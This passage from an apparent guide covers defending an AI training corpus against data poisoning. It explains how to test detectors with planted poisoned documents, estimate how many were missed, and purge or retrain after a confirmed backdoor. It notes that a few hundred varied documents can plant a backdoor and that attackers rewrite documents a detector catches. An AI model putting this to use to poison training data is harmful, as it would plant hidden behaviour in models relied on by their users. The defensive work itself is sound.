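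These limits apply only to the kind of poison that she planted. A detector that catches 300 documents full of random tokens may miss every one of 300 flattering comments about a company, so each kind of attack needs its own test. The documents also have to differ from each other, because if the author makes them from one template by changing the product name, they are closer to one test than to 300. A more demanding test lets the author see which documents the detector caught and rewrite them, as a persistent attacker would.

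The owner also has to test the detector's false-alarm rate. To confirm that the rate is below 0.1 per cent for Icelandic, the owner needs about 3,000 trusted Icelandic documents, and the detector must flag none of them.

The planted documents are themselves dangerous, because 300 could be enough to create a real backdoor. The test should run on a separate copy of the corpus, and before Ana signs the real one, a program should check that none of its documents match a hash on the secret list.

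### After a confirmed find

If a reviewer confirms that a technical note in shard 17 is poisoned, staff should pause any training run that uses the corpus and copy the note, with its hash and provenance tag, to isolated storage. NSA's sheet says that suspicious data should not be stored. That is sensible for the corpus, but investigators need a copy somewhere else.

A poisoner usually needs hundreds of documents, so staff should assume there are more. They can search the corpus for the script's web address and for distinctive phrases, then use the provenance tags to find other documents from the same site, crawler or contractor in the same period. They also need to check near-duplicates and any versions that a model rephrased.

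Comparing the results of two searches gives a rough estimate of how many poisoned documents both missed. Suppose the detector flags 60 of the attacker's documents, a search by source finds 100, and 30 appear in both sets. The source search found half of the detector's 60, so it probably found about half of all the attacker's documents, which suggests a total of 200. Together the searches found 130, so about 70 remain. This assumes the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious documents, the real total is higher.

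Staff then delete the documents from every mix and backup, and Ana signs the new version with a note explaining the deletion. They should also add the new kind of poison to the planted tests. NSA and its partners advise filtering the data again before each round of training or fine-tuning, which lets the owner look for attacks that were unknown the last time.

If a model has already trained on the documents, staff should test it with the suspected trigger and warn its users. Further training on clean data may weaken the backdoor, but the only way to be sure that the documents no longer affect the model is to retrain it without them. Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the first poisoned document saves little work, because when 250 such documents are spread randomly through a training run, the first appears, on average, 0.4 per cent of the way through.
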